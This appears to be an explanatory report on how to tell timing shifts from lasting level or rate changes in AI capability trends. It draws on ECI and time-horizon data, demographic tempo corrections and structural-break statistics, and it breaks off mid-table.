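# Distinguishing temporary timing shifts from real changes in AI progress trends

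## What separates a timing shift from a lasting change in progress?

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) track its progress over time through test scores, the length of the tasks a system can finish, and the amount of computing used to build it. Several of these measurements have risen along nearly straight lines for years, and forecasters extend the lines to estimate when AI will reach a given ability. Occasionally a result lands well off the line. Progress may have come early, in which case it will slow down until the old line catches up. It may have moved permanently to a higher line and continue at the old pace. Or the pace itself may have changed. These possibilities lead to different forecasts, but they can all produce the same numbers for the first few months.

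Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a recent case. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that it had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), higher than the trend of earlier models implied. The ECI is a general measure of ability maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, which had fitted such a trend to data from 1 September, before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined the index. Extended to mid-November, that trend gives a score of 168, and Epoch's 90% range for the next record-setting model is about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore about six points above the trend, at the upper edge of what ordinary scatter would produce.

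The six-point gap is approximate because Epoch changed the statistics behind the index a week before the newsletter, on 4 November according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry and Álvarez, 2026) presents the new method, whose scores may not be on quite the same scale as a line from the old one. Even if the gap is real, we can't tell from a score of 174 whether the next models will fall back to the old line, run parallel to it or move further away.

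### What the measurements capture

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Any single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, which often takes only months, so the ECI joins many of them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model *m* one ability, C_m, and each benchmark *b* one difficulty, D_b, and assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

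score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark climb as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fitting program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the recorded scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can share a scale without having taken the same tests, provided enough other models link the tests.

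ECI units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so 20 points is the gap between a leading model of June 2024 and one of August 2025. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, and its scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores.

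Trends in the ECI usually describe the frontier, the best score any model has achieved by a given date. The frontier rises in steps because it moves only when a new model beats the record. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and none of the roughly twenty models that followed by mid-August beat it.

The second widely used measure of ability is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts plot their logarithm, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that their ability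 scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is an input to progress, not a result, and it grows by multiplication. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

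Release counts, finally, are just the number of models that companies put out in a given period. They are easy to collect and say little about ability, though a busier calendar can make a frontier look as if it were rising faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore repeated its tests with values filled in for each day between releases. (Objections to the scales and to the calendar have a section of their own below.)

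### The lead over trend

The usual starting point is a straight line,

y(t) = a + bt

where *t* is the date, *a* is the level at the starting date and *b* is the rate of progress, for example in ECI points a year. A straight line is a reasonable default for the ECI. Ho and colleagues put no information about dates into their fit, and the abilities that came out still rose roughly linearly over time. In this report the trend is the path a measure would have followed had its earlier rate continued.

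Suppose the measure now stands at some level y(t). The trend reaches that level at the date (y(t) − a)/b. Subtracting today's date gives the lead over trend:

d(t) = (y(t) − a)/b − t

Dividing the gap in points by the yearly rate is a quick way to find how many months or years progress is ahead of the old schedule. The result is negative when progress is late.

Epoch AI's line rises by about 14 points a year. In mid-August 2026 the frontier was still at 162.5 while the line had reached 164.5, so the frontier trailed by two months or a little less. In September GPT-6 Astra arrived with 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which put the frontier almost exactly on the line. Fable 5.2 then gave it a lead of about five months. Because the lead changed this much within a single season, a single value means little on its own. The path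 the lead takes afterwards matters, and four paths cover the main cases.

In a timing shift, progress arrives earlier or later than the trend predicts, and the series then returns to its old path. When progress arrives early, its lead over the trend rises and then falls back to zero, which requires growth to run below the old rate for a while.

A level shift, as statisticians call it, is a one-time jump after which the series continues at the same rate as before. If the jump is J points, the lead rises to J/b and stays there.

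A rate change is a lasting change in the slope. If the rate goes from *b* to a higher rate *b′* at the date t₀, the lead is

d(t) = (b′/b − 1) × (t − t₀)

and grows in a straight line. Doubling the rate adds one month of lead every month. The date t₀ is a breakpoint, a term for any date at which a fitted trend changes its level or its slope.

When acceleration continues, the rate of progress keeps rising, and the lead grows faster and faster. Epoch tried several such curves in its 2026 report. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

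Each of the four has a counterpart for late progress: a delay that later models make up, a delay that stays the same size, a slower rate, and a rate that keeps falling.

Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year, which is about the rate Epoch AI estimated for the period after April 2024, up from about 8 before. A jump of 5 points equals a third of a year's progress, so it puts the series four months ahead of the trend. If the rate instead doubles to 30 points a year, the series gains 10 points in four months, while the old trend would have gained 5. The series is again 5 points, or four months, ahead, so an observer who looks only at month four cannot distinguish the jump from the faster rate.

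At the end of the first year, the jump is still 5 points above the old line, and the doubled rate is 15 points above it. If a timing shift was also 5 points ahead at month four and loses that lead over the next twelve months, growth in those twelve months is only 10 points, compared with 15 after a jump and 30 at the doubled rate. The table also includes a mild form of continuing acceleration, in which the yearly rate starts at 15 points and rises steadily by 15 points each year.

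| Points above the old line (lead in months) | Month 4 | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing shift | 5 (4) | 1.7 (1.3) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| One-time jump | 5 (4) | 5 (4) | 5 (4) | 5 (4) |
| Rate change, doubled | 5 (4) | 15 (12) | 20 (16) | 30 (24) |
| Continuing acceleration | 0.8 (0.7) | 7.5 (6) | 13.3 (10.7) | 30 (24) |

Steady acceleration (the last row) is the hardest of the four to notice at first, at less than a point after four months. It matches the doubled rate only after two years, but a year later it leads by 67.5 points to 45.

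Real series can combine these shapes. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Epoch's 2026 report compared reasoning models with other models and found both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Epoch AI also fitted a line to the non-reasoning models, with a slope of about 6 points a year. Measured against an extension of that line, OpenAI's o1-mini was about eight months ahead when it was released in September 2024, GPT-5 was 22 months ahead in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was almost three years ahead in June 2026. A jump alone would have left the lead near eight months. These figures depend on extending a line fitted to ten models well past the last of them, so the growth of the lead matters more than its exact size.

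How far ahead a model is depends on which trend it is compared with. Claude Fable 5 was almost three years ahead of the trend for non-reasoning models but only about two weeks ahead of the trend for reasoning models.

### Causes do not map neatly onto paths

Several causes can produce the same path, so naming a path after its presumed cause can mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to pack about six months of progress into two on Anthropic's own index. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up after a period behind the field. Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring future gains forward at a pace the company could not sustain. Models might be acquiring general skills for long tasks, in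 which case the speed-up should continue. Or AI might already be speeding up the work of Anthropic's researchers. Todd found the fluke or catch-up and the large training run the most plausible, without ruling out the others.

The large training run is an example of pull-forward: doing now what was planned for later, such as buying chips or running a big training run early. A rough calculation gives its size. In the estimates of Ho and colleagues, five times the training compute is worth about 0.27 of their original ability units, and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so a single fivefold increase would buy roughly half a year of progress. (Their estimate of what compute is worth comes from just three families of models and differs a good deal between them. The plausible range is something like four to seven months.)

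That half-year lead could still become either a timing shift or a one-time jump. If the company has used up its budget and its next runs are no bigger until the old growth plan catches up, the lead disappears. If its later runs grow from the new, larger size at the same yearly factor as before, the lead stays at half a year. Todd's description fits both cases, so to tell them apart, one has to know what the developer does next as well as what caused the good result.

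### No final total

Some quantities have an endpoint, at which we can tell whether a change affected only timing. When women postpone births, yearly birth rates fall for a time, but demographers can eventually count how many children each generation had and see whether the births were late or never happened. A single benchmark has an endpoint too, since no model can score above 100%. If models reach that ceiling a year early, the final score is the same as it would have been.

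The ECI avoids such ceilings by design, because Epoch adds harder benchmarks as the old ones fill up. This is what makes it usable over many years. It also takes away the final total against which one could check whether a gain was merely early. On a straight line without an end, the difficulty goes deeper than a lack of data. Move the whole trend forward by a period *s*, permanently, and the result is

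a + b(t + s) = (a + bs) + bt

The left side describes progress that reaches every level *s* earlier, and the right side describes the same line as progress that is *bs* points higher at every date. At 15 points a year, "everything from now on comes four months early" means the same as "everything from now on is 5 points higher", so no amount of further data could favour one description over the other. A timing shift, as defined above, therefore has to include the return to the old path, because without it nothing distinguishes the shift from a one-time jump.

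A timing shift can look like a lasting acceleration, depending on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a time horizon that doubles every four months moves permanently four months ahead of schedule. At every date after the shift, it is twice as long as it would have been. The gap is 1 hour when the old trend is at 1 hour and 8 hours when it is at 8, which looks like runaway acceleration on a chart with a linear axis, even though the lead stays at four months. It is therefore safer to measure how early a result is than how large the gap has become.

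### Consequences for forecasts

Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Suppose progress had left that trend in October 2025, in one of the ways worked out above. A timing shift that ends before 2028 would bring forward only the capabilities due during the shift, so the 17-week horizon would still arrive in October 2028. A four-month jump would bring that horizon forward to June 2028, and every later milestone would also arrive four months early. A doubled rate of progress would halve the three-year wait, so the 17-week horizon would arrive in April 2027.

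The difference between the cases matters more for more distant capabilities. For a level that the old trend would reach in ten years, the jump still saves four months. The doubled rate saves five years, and the mild continuing acceleration from the table saves more than six, although for a level three years away it saves slightly less than the doubled rate. Todd expects that if current trends continue, they would lead to something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) in three to four years, and that an acceleration could do so in one to two.

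For Fable 5.2, the frontier score in November 2027 would be about 182 if the six points are a timing shift that has ended by then, about 188 if they are a one-time jump, and about 202 if the rate of progress doubles from now on. The doubled rate should be fairly easy to recognise by then. The other two cases would be harder to tell apart because they differ by only six points, and Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone was seven points wide, from 159 to 166.

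## Can the correction for postponed births be applied to AI?

Demographers have studied the same problem for more than a century, and unlike AI progress, births have a final total. Demographers separate the tempo of births (when in life people have children) from the quantum (how many children they have in all). If fewer babies are born this year, either one may have changed.

The standard yearly measure, the total fertility rate, is the sum of the birth rates of women at each age in a single calendar year. It gives the number of children a woman would have if she spent her whole life under that year's rates, which no actual woman does. Nobody can know with certainty how many children a cohort, a group of women born in the same year, will have until its members are about 50.

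In a series of papers beginning in 1956, the demographer Norman Ryder showed that the yearly figure is misleading when cohorts change when they have children. *Tempo Effects* (2017), a set of university course notes, illustrates this with invented cohorts that all have three children per woman. The oldest cohorts average 0.8 children per woman at ages 15 to 24, 1.6 at 25 to 34 and 0.6 at 35 to 44. The next cohort has children slightly later, averaging 0.6, 1.7 and 0.7 at those ages. All later cohorts average 0.4, 1.8 and 0.8. Each row below adds up the births of three different cohorts in the same decade.

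| Decade | Ages 15–24 | Ages 25–34 | Ages 35–44 | Total fertility rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

The rate falls to 2.7 although no cohort has fewer children than before, then climbs back to 3.0 and stays there. It doesn't rise above 3.0 when the postponed births arrive, because every later cohort also waits, so no decade gets extra births. Over the three low decades, the rate falls short of 3.0 by a total of 0.6. That equals three children multiplied by 0.2 decades, the increase in the average age at birth.

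### The correction and its results

The faster the age at birth rises, the more it lowers the rate, while a high but steady age does not lower it. Ortega and Kohler (2002), in *Measuring Low Fertility*, trace this insight to the statisticians Hooker and Yule, who studied postponed marriages around 1900. Bongaarts and Feeney (1998) published a usable correction much later, in *On the quantum and tempo of fertility*.

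The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose women have Q children each, and the delay in their births grows by *r* years every calendar year. Write R(t) for the total delay by date *t*. A birth that happens at *t* would have happened at *t* − R(t) on the original schedule. As one calendar year passes, *t* advances by 1, but the position on the original schedule advances by only 1 − *r*. The year therefore contains the births of just 1 − *r* years of the old schedule:

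observed rate = Q × (1 − r)

Dividing both sides by 1 − *r* recovers the quantum:

adjusted rate = observed rate / (1 − r)

The correction uses *r*, the yearly change in mothers' mean age at birth. If the observed rate is 1.6 and the mean age rises by 0.2 years each year, the adjusted rate is 1.6 / (1 − 0.2) = 2.0. When the mean age falls, *r* is negative and the correction lowers the rate.

Bongaarts and Feeney make the calculation separately for first births, second births and so on, and then add the results. Otherwise, a decline in large families would look like earlier childbearing, because fourth and fifth children tend to have older mothers, and having fewer of these births lowers the mothers' mean age.

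The observed fertility rate in the United States had been below replacement level, roughly 2.1 children per woman, for 25 years. When Bongaarts and Feeney applied the correction, they found that the underlying level had stayed very close to two throughout, and that the rising age at childbearing accounted for most of the shortfall that had alarmed people. They also attributed most of Taiwan's below-replacement fertility since the mid-1980s to timing.

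Researchers can check results like these against cohorts that have finished having children. *The quantum and tempo of life-cycle events* (Bongaarts and Feeney, 2006) compared yearly fertility rates in France from 1975 to 1999 with the completed family sizes of the cohorts who were having children then. The yearly rate averaged 1.80 children per woman, and the cohorts averaged 2.08. The mean age at birth was rising by 0.125 years a year, so the formula predicts a yearly rate of 2.08 × (1 − 0.125) = 1.82. France is a favourable case because its fertility hardly changed over the period.

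Deaths give an even cleaner check, because everyone dies exactly once, which makes the quantum 1. For adult women in England and Wales, Bongaarts and Feeney calculated an equivalent total for deaths of about 0.86. The mean age at death was rising by about 0.14 years a year, and 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. So the arithmetic works well when the total is known or nearly constant.

### Objections from other demographers

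The formula assumes that women of every age postpone births by the same amount. In *On the Quantum and Tempo of Fertility*, van Imhoff and Keilman (2000) objected that cohorts change their timing in much more complicated ways, and that the method uses unsuitable birth rates. Van Imhoff (2001) developed both points in *On the impossibility of inferring cohort fertility measures from period fertility measures*. For instance, the contraceptive pill reached some women at the start of their childbearing years and others when they already had most of their children, so it was unlikely to delay everyone's births equally. Data from the Netherlands and Norway violated the assumption.

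The complaint about birth rates is that the correction divides first births at each age by all women of that age, including those who already have a child. Suppose 25-year-olds have unusually few first births this year. Next year more 26-year-olds will still be childless, and first births at 26 will rise even if the behaviour of childless women stays the same. Timing estimates based on these rates will partly reflect this change in the make-up of the population.

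van Imhoff also compared the corrected series with what cohorts eventually did. It was only slightly closer to the truth than the uncorrected one. Both dropped sharply at the end of the baby boom, when women switched from having children earlier to having them later, while completed family size followed a much smoother path.

Defenders answer that the correction was never meant to forecast how many children women will eventually have. Ortega and Kohler describe it as a counterfactual, the rate that would have been observed this year if nobody had changed the timing of births. In *Tempo-Adjusted Period Parity Progression Measures, Fertility Postponement and Completed Cohort Fertility*, Kohler and Ortega (2002) accept that the adjusted rate can't be used to predict how many children today's young women will have, since this depends on the future course of both quantum and tempo. Rodríguez's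 *Demographic translation and tempo effects* nevertheless gave the underlying model a cohort interpretation, using a family of statistical models in which people go through the same events at a faster or slower pace.

The counterfactual reply is fair, but if the adjusted rate doesn't establish how many children women will eventually have, it can't settle whether missing births are only delayed or will never happen, which is what most readers of a fertility chart want to know. Van Imhoff raised this problem, arguing that it is unclear whose "completed fertility" the rate describes if it belongs to no actual cohort.

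A narrower problem is that the correction follows the mean age at birth and assumes that the spread of ages around it stays the same. *Variance effects in the Bongaarts-Feeney formula* (Kohler and Philipov, 2001) showed that a changing spread biases both the mean age and the adjusted rate, and extended the formula to allow for it. The effect mattered in Sweden's baby boom and bust. *A sensitivity analysis of the Bongaarts-Feeney new method for adjusting bias* (Zeng and Land, 2001) found that the simpler assumption usually causes little error, because the shape of the age pattern tends to change at a steady rate except in abnormal conditions. This finding is less reassuring for AI than for a long, slow drift towards later motherhood, because people ask about timing in AI mainly after something abnormal, such as a sudden pause or an unusually large training run.

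Sweden also shows that better data can make part of the method work. Its total fertility rate rose from 1.74 in 1985 to 2.13 in 1990, then fell to 1.51 by 1998. Kohler and Ortega divided first births by the number of childless women only and corrected those rates for timing. Their estimate of the lifetime chance of having at least one child stayed fairly constant through the rise and fall, whereas the original correction still produced large swings. They also cite studies of Danish twins and of several other populations in which a later first birth leads to a smaller family. Postponement can therefore reduce the quantum, so timing and quantum are not fully separate even in principle. Ryder himself had reached a similar view by 1980.

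There is also a dispute about whether timing is a distortion at all. In 1966 Japan's total fertility rate fell by 27% because couples avoided having children in the Year of the Fire Horse, which popular astrology considered an unlucky birth year for girls. A demographer projecting the size of Japanese families should remove the dip, but one explaining the births of 1966 should leave it in, because the dip is what needs explaining. Similarly, someone forecasting AI abilities in 2030 would rather remove the effect of early release dates, while someone asking why several strong models came out in one spring has to count those dates as part of the answer.

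### An invented laboratory

No published work seems to have applied this correction to AI releases, benchmark scores or computing power, so an invented example has to do. Imagine a laboratory that plans one release a year. It gradually brings its schedule forward, by a further 0.1 year for each calendar year that passes. After ten years it is a full year ahead and has made 11 releases instead of 10, or 1.1 a year. Because dates are moving earlier, *r* is −0.1, and the correction gives

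1.1 / (1 − (−0.1)) = 1.1 / 1.1 = 1.0

which is the planned rate.

Now suppose the laboratory stops getting further ahead of its plan but keeps its one-year lead. The release planned for year 12 comes out in year 11, the one planned for year 13 in year 12, and so on. The count falls from 1.1 to 1.0 and stays there without a dip, for the same reason that the total fertility rate above returned to 3.0 without a surge. If the release dates then slip back toward the plan by 0.1 year each year, the count falls below the planned rate, to 0.9, until the lead is gone.

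| Stage | Lead on the plan | r | Releases a year | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates keep moving forward | Grows by 0.1 year a year | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Dates hold their new place | Stays at 1 year | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dates slip back | Shrinks by 0.1 year a year | +0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

If the laboratory suddenly returned to its original calendar, the change would look more dramatic. The eleventh release came out in year 10 and the twelfth would come out in year 12, leaving a two-year gap. An outsider might mistake this return to plan for a crisis at the laboratory.

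People who borrow the formula have to measure *r* per calendar year, not per release. If the laboratory moves its schedule forward by 0.1 year with each release, releases come every 0.9 years and the count is 1.11 a year. The advance per calendar year is then 0.11, which is the figure to use in the correction. Demographers have to make the same distinction, because Ryder's original version tracked the mean age from cohort to cohort, while Bongaarts and Feeney track it from year to year.

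### Why the correction fails without a plan

The example works because it states the laboratory's plan. Without the plan, an observer would see only a release every 0.91 years and couldn't tell whether the laboratory had planned one release a year and kept moving the dates earlier, or had planned 1.1 a year all along.

For births, the second piece of information is the mother's age, which is recorded on the birth certificate. Registrars therefore know both how many babies were born and how old their mothers were, and the correction uses the ages to adjust the count. A model release has a date but nothing equivalent to the mother's age. If the time since the previous release is used as a substitute, that gap shrinks once in the example, from 1 year to 0.91, and then stays constant. Its yearly change is then zero, so the formula makes no adjustment and returns 1.1.

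Another substitute would be the lead over trend, but this runs into a circle. When the rate of progress rises from *b* to *b′*, the lead grows by *b′/b* − 1 years each year. Treating that growth as an advance in timing means setting *r* = −(*b′/b* − 1), and the adjusted rate becomes

b′ / (1 + b′/b − 1) = b′ / (b′/b) = b

Used this way, the correction always returns the old rate, so it would classify any acceleration as only a change in timing. For example, Epoch AI dated a speed-up to April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The lead over the old trend then grows by 0.875 years a year, and the corrected rate is 15 / 1.875 = 8 points a year, the same as before the speed-up.

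Women can't have children at ever younger ages, so a negative *r* for births has to return to zero within a generation or so. No similar limit prevents a laboratory from bringing its releases forward by 0.1 year every year indefinitely, and a laboratory that does so is faster.

The idea of a closed cohort is also hard to apply to AI. A cohort of women has a fixed starting membership, and demographers can count how many are still childless at any age. The set of AI projects that might produce a release has no fixed membership, because companies enter, merge or drop out. One training effort may also produce a single model or a family of five. More releases in a year might just reflect more laboratories, much as a larger number of childless 26-year-olds raises first births with no change in behaviour.

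The assumption of uniform postponement is no more plausible for AI laboratories than it was for women. A chip shortage may delay the largest training runs without affecting small models. A baby also counts as one birth whenever it arrives, but a laboratory that moves a release date may change the model it releases. For example, a model released three months early may have had three months less training.

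The lack of a completed total is the most serious problem, because it rules out the kind of check that was possible for France. Even a completed total can mislead about the past. Ryder also measured timing by the share of each cohort's lifetime births that fell in a given year. Ortega and Kohler point out that if a war later keeps some cohorts from having the rest of their children, their pre-war births become a larger share of a smaller total. These women would then wrongly appear to have had children early. Similarly, if a government stopped a laboratory from releasing anything after 2027, its releases before 2027 would appear rushed under the same calculation.

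Demographers also face the ambiguity between "earlier" and "higher". According to *Tempo Effects*, it arises when adult death rates follow the Gompertz curve, a standard model in which the risk of death grows exponentially with age. A shift of deaths to later ages is then indistinguishable from a proportional fall in death rates at every age. The data fit both explanations until lifespans stop increasing. After that, death rates at each age should rise again if the longer lives came from postponed deaths, but they can stay low if the rates themselves had fallen.

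### What AI forecasters can still borrow

The warning about yearly rates does apply to AI. *Tempo Effects* describes an imaginary pill that stops everyone from ageing or dying for three months. Each person gains three months of life. But death rates for that year fall by 25%, and life expectancy in a country like the United States in 2002 rises by about 3.6 years, because it is calculated as if everyone got a new pill every year.

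An AI forecaster can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. In a year that includes the four-month jump from the earlier example, the frontier gains 20 ECI points instead of the usual 15. A forecaster who assumes that rate for three years would predict a gain of 60 points, but the actual gain would be 50, with 45 at the usual rate plus 5 from the jump.

A partial version of the correction might also work for a fixed list of projects with announced opening dates, such as all the data centres that companies had promised by a certain January. Analysts could follow every project on the list and count how many opened early, opened late or never opened. This would give them a closed group, a schedule and a final total, but only for that list. Announced dates are also often more optimistic than the companies' actual plans.

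The most useful practice to borrow from demography may be stating what happens next as an assumption. Kohler and Ortega project completed families under two scenarios, in which postponement either stops after the latest year of data or continues at the same pace. The invented laboratory has made 11 releases by year 10. By year 20 it will have made 22 if it keeps moving further ahead of its plan, 21 if its lead stops growing, and 20 if it gradually returns to the plan. The release record up to year 10 is the same in all three cases.

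## How do statistical tests tell a one-time jump from a faster trend?

Without a known plan or a final total, an analyst has only the shape of the series to go on. The usual approach is to fit a line that may break at some date, and then to check whether the break improves the fit by more than chance would. The line is

y = a + bt + J·D + c·D·(t − t₀)

As before, *a* is the starting level, *b* the old yearly rate and t₀ the breakpoint. D equals 0 before the breakpoint and 1 after it. J is the size of a jump in points, and *c* is the change in the yearly rate. A one-time jump has a positive J and a *c* of zero, while a rate change has a positive *c* and a J of zero. Both can also be positive. After the breakpoint, the lead over trend is (J + c(t − t₀))/b years, so J sets the lead at the start and *c* determines how fast it grows.

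The equation has no separate term for a timing shift. While the lead from early progress is shrinking, the fit shows a positive J and a negative *c*. Once the series returns to its old path, the equation needs a second breakpoint.

A handful of results is rarely enough to estimate J and *c* separately. With three or four noisy scores just after the breakpoint, a line that starts high and rises slowly can fit about as well as one that starts low and rises fast. (The next section covers how long this ambiguity lasts.) Some analysts avoid the problem by fixing J at zero, which forces the two lines to meet at the breakpoint. That leaves one fewer number to estimate, but even a pure jump will then appear as a change in slope.

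### The Chow test and the cost of searching

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break in 1960. It compares the errors around one line with the errors around two separate lines, one for each side of the breakpoint:

F = [(S₀ − S₁) / 2] / [S₁ / (n − 4)]

S₀ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ is the same sum around the two lines, and *n* is the number of models. The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, J and *c*, and *n* − 4 is the number of models minus the four coefficients fitted in total. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, a 2026 paper on climate statistics, explains that S₁ can never be larger than S₀ because both lines can be set equal to the single line. Since two lines fit at least as well even when the trend hasn't changed, only a large F counts as evidence of a change.

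The textbook threshold for a large F is valid only if the analyst picked the date before seeing the data. In practice, people look at a chart, notice a bend and test for a break there. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the theory for searching across dates. The analyst calculates F at every date that isn't too close to either end of the series, takes the largest value (the sup-F) and compares it with the largest values that the same search would produce in data without a break.

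Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran such a search on TasteVal, a benchmark of research skill. Models propose experiments for eight machine-learning tasks and interpret the results, while a separate AI system writes and runs the code. The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert needed 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach some score and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to 17 models that were at the frontier at release.

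F peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. To see how often chance would produce such a peak, Jaffe and Sherburn generated 3,000 artificial series from the single line and its errors, and repeated the whole search on each. Fewer than one in a thousand had a peak as high. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months after it (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months).

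Fitting two separate lines also allows for a jump between them. In a rough refit to the published multipliers, the later line starts about 1.5 times higher than where the earlier one ends. By September 2026 the faster doubling had contributed a further factor of more than five, so most of the change is in the rate. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a hinge, where the two lines must meet, which gave a doubling time of 2.5 months.

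The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell on GPT-5.2 in 48% of resamples and on GPT-5.4, three months later, in 20%. When they excluded the two newest models, 82% of resamples still showed a significant break.

TasteVal's second measure compares the quality of the final result with the expert's, regardless of how much compute the model used. On this measure, F peaked at 7.2, on the same December date. With 17 models and a date fixed in advance, an F that large would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. After allowing for the search over dates, Jaffe and Sherburn put the probability at 12% and kept a single trend line, with quality doubling every 14.6 months.

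The same runs show a sharp acceleration in how quickly models reach a good result, but no clear acceleration in how good the final result is. This can happen when scores flatten out during a run, because a slightly better experimenter then reaches the expert's final score much sooner. Anyone citing TasteVal as evidence of acceleration should say which measure they mean.

Even a search-adjusted test treats each model's error as independent of the others. This is doubtful for AI because companies often build several releases on one base model. An unusually good base lifts all of them, which can look like a break in the trend.

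### The speed-up dated to 2024

Another way to guard against an over-flexible curve is to charge it for each number it estimates. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

where S is the sum of squared errors and *k* is the number of estimated parameters. Lower is better. The first part falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with every parameter.

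Epoch AI used this criterion in its first analysis of the 2024 speed-up, which covered 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 set a record on the ECI. Epoch fitted a hinge to those 17, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and kept the date with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The fitted rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year, which Epoch described as a 90% acceleration (the fitted ratio is 1.85).

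The BIC, where lower is better, was 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the hinge, a modest advantage for the hinge. With 17 points, the BIC adds a penalty of ln 17, or about 2.8, for each parameter. The hinge has two more parameters than the line, a second slope and a date, so its penalty was about 5.7 higher, but its better fit lowered the BIC by about 9. The straight line already accounted for roughly 94% of the variation, and the hinge raised this to 96.5%.

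Epoch translated the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the scores are 5.7 times as probable under the hinge as under the line. Someone who initially thought the line four times as likely as the hinge would end up only slightly favouring the hinge. The hinge had the better BIC in about 80% of the datasets that Epoch resampled from the 17 points. The 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up factor and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the speed-up.

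Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024 on their original scale, after which the rate of progress was 1.95 times as high. This was just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. Their result adds little independent support to the ECI finding, because the ECI grew out of their method and uses the same collection of benchmarks.

The whole date range ends before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. This doesn't rule them out as the cause, because a hinge can bend but can't jump. If reasoning models raised the frontier suddenly in September, a hinge could reach the higher level only by bending upwards some months earlier.

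The lines that Epoch AI later fitted to reasoning and non-reasoning models show how large this effect can be. On the day of the o1 releases, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, so J is 4.7 points, and *c* is about 7.8 points a year. The two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. A jump in September combined with a faster rate would therefore shift a fitted hinge towards a date near the one Epoch found, even if nothing special happened in April.

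Comparisons between models released at about the same time support the jump, because general change over time can't explain a difference between them. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, which scored 141.8. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, which scored 137.6. DeepSeek's models offer a closer comparison because the company trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base as its earlier model V3. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, about as much as the non-reasoning trend line rises in a year.

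Scores from after Epoch's first dataset ended separately support the faster rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro held the record in December 2025 with 155.1. The old rate of 8.3 points a year would have taken the frontier to about 159 by 9 June 2026, and the new rate to about 163. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on that day. Individual scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so the match is partly luck, but if the frontier had jumped once and returned to its old rate, the score would probably have been lower.

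### Why prediction is a harder test

Extra parameters nearly always help a curve pass close to the points used to fit it, but they help predict later points only if they describe a real pattern. A curve that bends to meet one unusually strong model will usually fit the next model poorly. Cross-validation checks for this by hiding part of the data, fitting each curve to the rest and measuring the errors on the hidden part.

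Epoch AI took this approach in its April 2026 report. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
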